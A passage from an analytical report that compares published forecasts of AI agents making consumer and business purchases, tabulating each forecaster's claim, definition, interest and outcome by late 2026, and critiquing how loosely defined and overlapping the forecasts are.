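Most published forecasts are about shopping, and few measure delegated agents. Bain's *2030 Forecast* and Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* cover US online sales. TechNode Global reports a worldwide forecast by the market research firm Juniper Research, and the World Economic Forum article quotes a larger one by the consultancy McKinsey. *Έκθεση Mastercard* (Δούνης, 2026) reports Mastercard's forecast of the number of users.

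The target dates of some forecasts have already passed. Axios' *Visa preps for AI holiday shoppers, agentic commerce* (2025) quoted a Visa executive who thought 2026 could be the first holiday season in which agents made a measurable share of purchases. Visa made a stronger forecast that December. The software company Salesforce forecast AI's influence on Cyber Week, the days around Black Friday. Galaxy Research's *26 Crypto, Bitcoin, DeFi, and AI Predictions for 2026* (2025) included a forecast for x402.

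| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What counts | Forecaster's interest | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, November 2025 | AI agents influence $73bn of Cyber Week 2025 sales | Recommendations and customer service too | Sells AI agents to retailers | Missed; Salesforce later reported $67bn |
| State of AI Report, 2025 | A big retailer gets over 5% of online sales from agentic checkout, and spending on ads for agents reaches $5bn | Purchases that an agent completes | Its publisher invests in AI companies | Missed, by its own grading |
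| Visa, December 2025 | Millions of consumers complete purchases through agents by the 2026 holidays | Not defined; may include approved purchases | Earns fees on card payments | Due now; depends on the definition |
| Galaxy Research, December 2025 | x402 reaches 30% of Base's daily transactions in 2026 | Number of payments | Crypto finance company | Far short in May; due at year end |
| Juniper, via TechNode Global | $1.5trn worldwide in 2030, from $8bn in 2026 | Value of agentic commerce | Sells market research | Open |
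| Bain, undated | $300–500bn in the US by 2030 | Purchases that agents start, influence or complete | Advises companies on AI | Open |
| Morgan Stanley, undated | $190–385bn in the US by 2030 | Spending through "agentic shoppers" | Serves companies and investors in the sector | Open |
| McKinsey, via the World Economic Forum | $3–5trn worldwide by 2030 | Sales that agents "orchestrate" | Advises companies on AI | Open |
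| Mastercard, via Δούνης, September 2026 | Over one consumer in ten regularly buys online through agents by 2030 | People, whatever they spend | Earns fees on card payments | Open |

McKinsey's upper forecast for 2030 is $5trn a year, or about $14bn a day worldwide. Even if that forecast came true and agents made every purchase without approval, the euro area's share would probably be well below a systemic threshold of €10bn a day.

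Juniper's forecast implies a doubling about every six months, within the range used earlier. Juniper names trust as the main barrier and expects agents to complement existing checkouts in the near term.

Whether Visa's forecast came true depends on which purchases count. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that agents placed about one order in 6,150. Global online holiday sales were $1.29trn in 2025, which would be about 13 billion orders at $100 each. One in 6,150 of those is about 2 million, which would barely meet Visa's "millions" if that rate held worldwide all season and nearly every order came from a different person. If purchases that the customer confirms also count, Alipay alone passed the mark in one week of February.

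Confusing assistants with agents can distort a forecast by years. In *Cyber Week 2025*, Salesforce said that "AI and agents" had influenced 20% of all orders, worth $67bn, through product recommendations and customer service conversations. That share is more than a thousand times the one in 6,150 orders that agents placed on Black Friday a year later. Anyone who used 20% as today's level of agent purchases would skip ten doublings, or five years at one doubling every six months.

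Influence also grows at a different speed. The Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026), a repost of the company's announcement, gives a forecast of $75.8bn for Cyber Week 2026. That is 13% above the previous year's result, and at that rate the total would take more than five years to double. The forecast is little help in predicting the use of delegated agents, which could grow much faster from almost nothing.

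The State of AI Report missed its forecast because it treated capacity as use. According to its *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?*, OpenAI began letting US users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. Payment networks were also building links for agents. Shops were ready to sell to agents long before many customers wanted to delegate a purchase. By the report's own count, 33 of the 69 AI forecasts graded so far were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That 48% hit rate doesn't show how likely any single forecast is to be right, because some were far bolder than others.

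Galaxy's forecast was based on transaction counts, which people can raise cheaply without using real agents. If Base handles about 10 million transactions a day, someone would need about 4.3 million extra x402 payments to reach the forecast 30% for one day. At the quarter of a cent each that Ling and colleagues estimated, the network fees would be about $11,000.

Other predictions are worded so loosely that they cannot be proven wrong. *When AI agents start making payments* (Kennedy, 2026) quotes Brian Armstrong, the founder of Coinbase, as saying that "very soon" more AI agents than humans would be making transactions. He gave no date and did not say what counts as an agent. He also has an interest in the outcome, since Coinbase created x402. Forrester's *Predictions 2026* more cautiously expected businesses to embrace agentic payments in 2026 while most consumers held back. That matches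 the difference between treasurers and savers, but "embrace" is too vague to score.

Experts inside finance expect fast adoption. In CCAF's survey, 24% of 602 respondents said that agentic AI had already arrived in financial services, and 81% expected it by 2030. The 2030 figure was 91% among companies that sell AI, 90% among financial firms and 65% among regulators. Companies that sell AI have an interest in predicting fast adoption, while regulators see less of what firms do. Half of the financial firms also expected AI to match people at every task by 2030, so part of their confidence about agents depends on that expectation. The survey asked whether the technology would arrive, and a respondent could answer yes while expecting it to control very little money.

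Some of these dozen forecasts share sources. Bain and the State of AI Report both quote Salesforce's figures, and the World Economic Forum article repeats McKinsey's estimate. A forecaster who raised the odds for each forecast would count some evidence twice.

Forecasting platforms are more independent but have little on the subject. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question on the share of US payments that will settle in real time in 2028. Only eight forecasters answered, with a median of 3.8% and a range of about 1% to 17%. Faster payments would help agents but are not evidence that anyone uses agents. In August 2025 Metaculus opened a question on whether a G7 central bank or finance ministry would, before 2032, credit an AI forecasting system as a key reason for heading off a crisis. The 36 forecasters put the probability at 9%, but the question is about officials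 using AI to predict crises, not agents that move money. The three questions defined earlier, on payments, the Financial Policy Committee and a stress event, would suit such a platform. Forecasts from a few dozen people with no product to sell would be a useful check on the 20%, 10% and 10% estimates used here.
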